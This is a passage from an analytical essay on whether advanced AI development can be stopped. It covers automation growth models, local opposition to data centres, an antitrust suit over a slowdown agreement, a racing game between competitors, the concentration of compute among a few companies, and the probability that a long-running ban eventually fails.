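They then simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even with such fast improvement, growth eventually falls back to a low rate if people must always do a few essential tasks.

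These results rest on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, and call this a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much earlier. The timing of automation is also the main disagreement with Davidson and colleagues. Both models can produce an explosion, but they differ mostly in how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy before machines take them over.

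The inevitability argument has a timing problem. General intelligence would remove many of the weak links, but its development must be funded first, so the economic loops are likely to be weakest when they are needed to fund the research. However, AI companies need only enough revenue and investment to buy the next generation of chips, not an economic explosion. Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold even though GDP grew slowly.

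Weak links might also affect whether people allow the work to continue. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system. Voters might then see serious harm before they see much of the promised wealth.

### Whether people keep permitting it

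Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report, citing The Economist. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend in about five weeks. Developers can also move a project to a more welcoming town. Local refusals can raise costs and cause delays, but they would have to spread to most suitable places to stop the research.

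Leaders of AI companies have supported a slowdown. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued all four, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

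The suit shows that companies may take on legal risk by agreeing to slow down. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court could see an agreed slowdown in much the same way. A company that slows down alone avoids this problem but may lose customers and investors. A government could remove the legal risk by granting an exemption or ordering the slowdown.

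The calls for a slowdown had no obvious effect on spending. In late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, almost the same as in July. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries. Companies commit to such projects long in advance, so a change of mind might take a year or more to show. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) cites METR's finding that the pace had doubled, but most of the year METR measured came before September.

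### Competition and control over chips

People who think nobody can stop AI development usually point to competition. Suppose two companies each decide whether to stop or continue. The numbers rank the results for one of the companies, with 4 as the best.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by continuing, whether its rival continues or stops. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and each gets 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both stopped. Governments may face the same choice, as the West Point cadets who spoke to Chalmers believed.

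But the argument depends on how the company values each outcome. If it thinks that winning the race would be dangerous even for the winner, it might prefer stopping together to continuing while the rival stops. Its best choice is then to stop as long as it can trust the rival to do the same. Inspections can provide some of that trust, and penalties can make continuing less attractive. A joint stop is therefore possible even though competition puts a company that stops alone at a disadvantage.

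A joint stop looks more feasible because so few companies control the hardware. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest of the industry depends on a handful of chip suppliers, including Nvidia and Broadcom. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, and a government could demand much more information. Fear of a foreign rival may be exaggerated in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, though comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries.

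Controlling chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year for ten years, a training run that needs a million chips today would need about 17, and no inspector could find every group of 17 chips. A stop would slow this progress, because most algorithmic research uses large amounts of compute. It would work best if it covered research as well as large training runs, and if governments began it while training still required a huge number of chips.

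### The inevitability that remains

A defender of the inevitability argument can reply that a ban has to succeed every year, while general intelligence has to arrive only once. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails within 50 years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

and within a century it is 87 percent. Over a long enough period, failure becomes practically certain.

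The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk halved every decade, because inspectors got better or people lost interest in building such systems, the ban would have only about a 33 percent chance of ever failing. People could also choose to lift the ban once they knew how to build general intelligence safely, which would not be a failure of control.

An automated researcher could make general intelligence likely for as long as people fund the work and allow it. It might even make refusing harder every year, as finishing the work takes fewer chips and less money. But people could still refuse, and they sometimes give up a great deal to avoid outcomes they fear.
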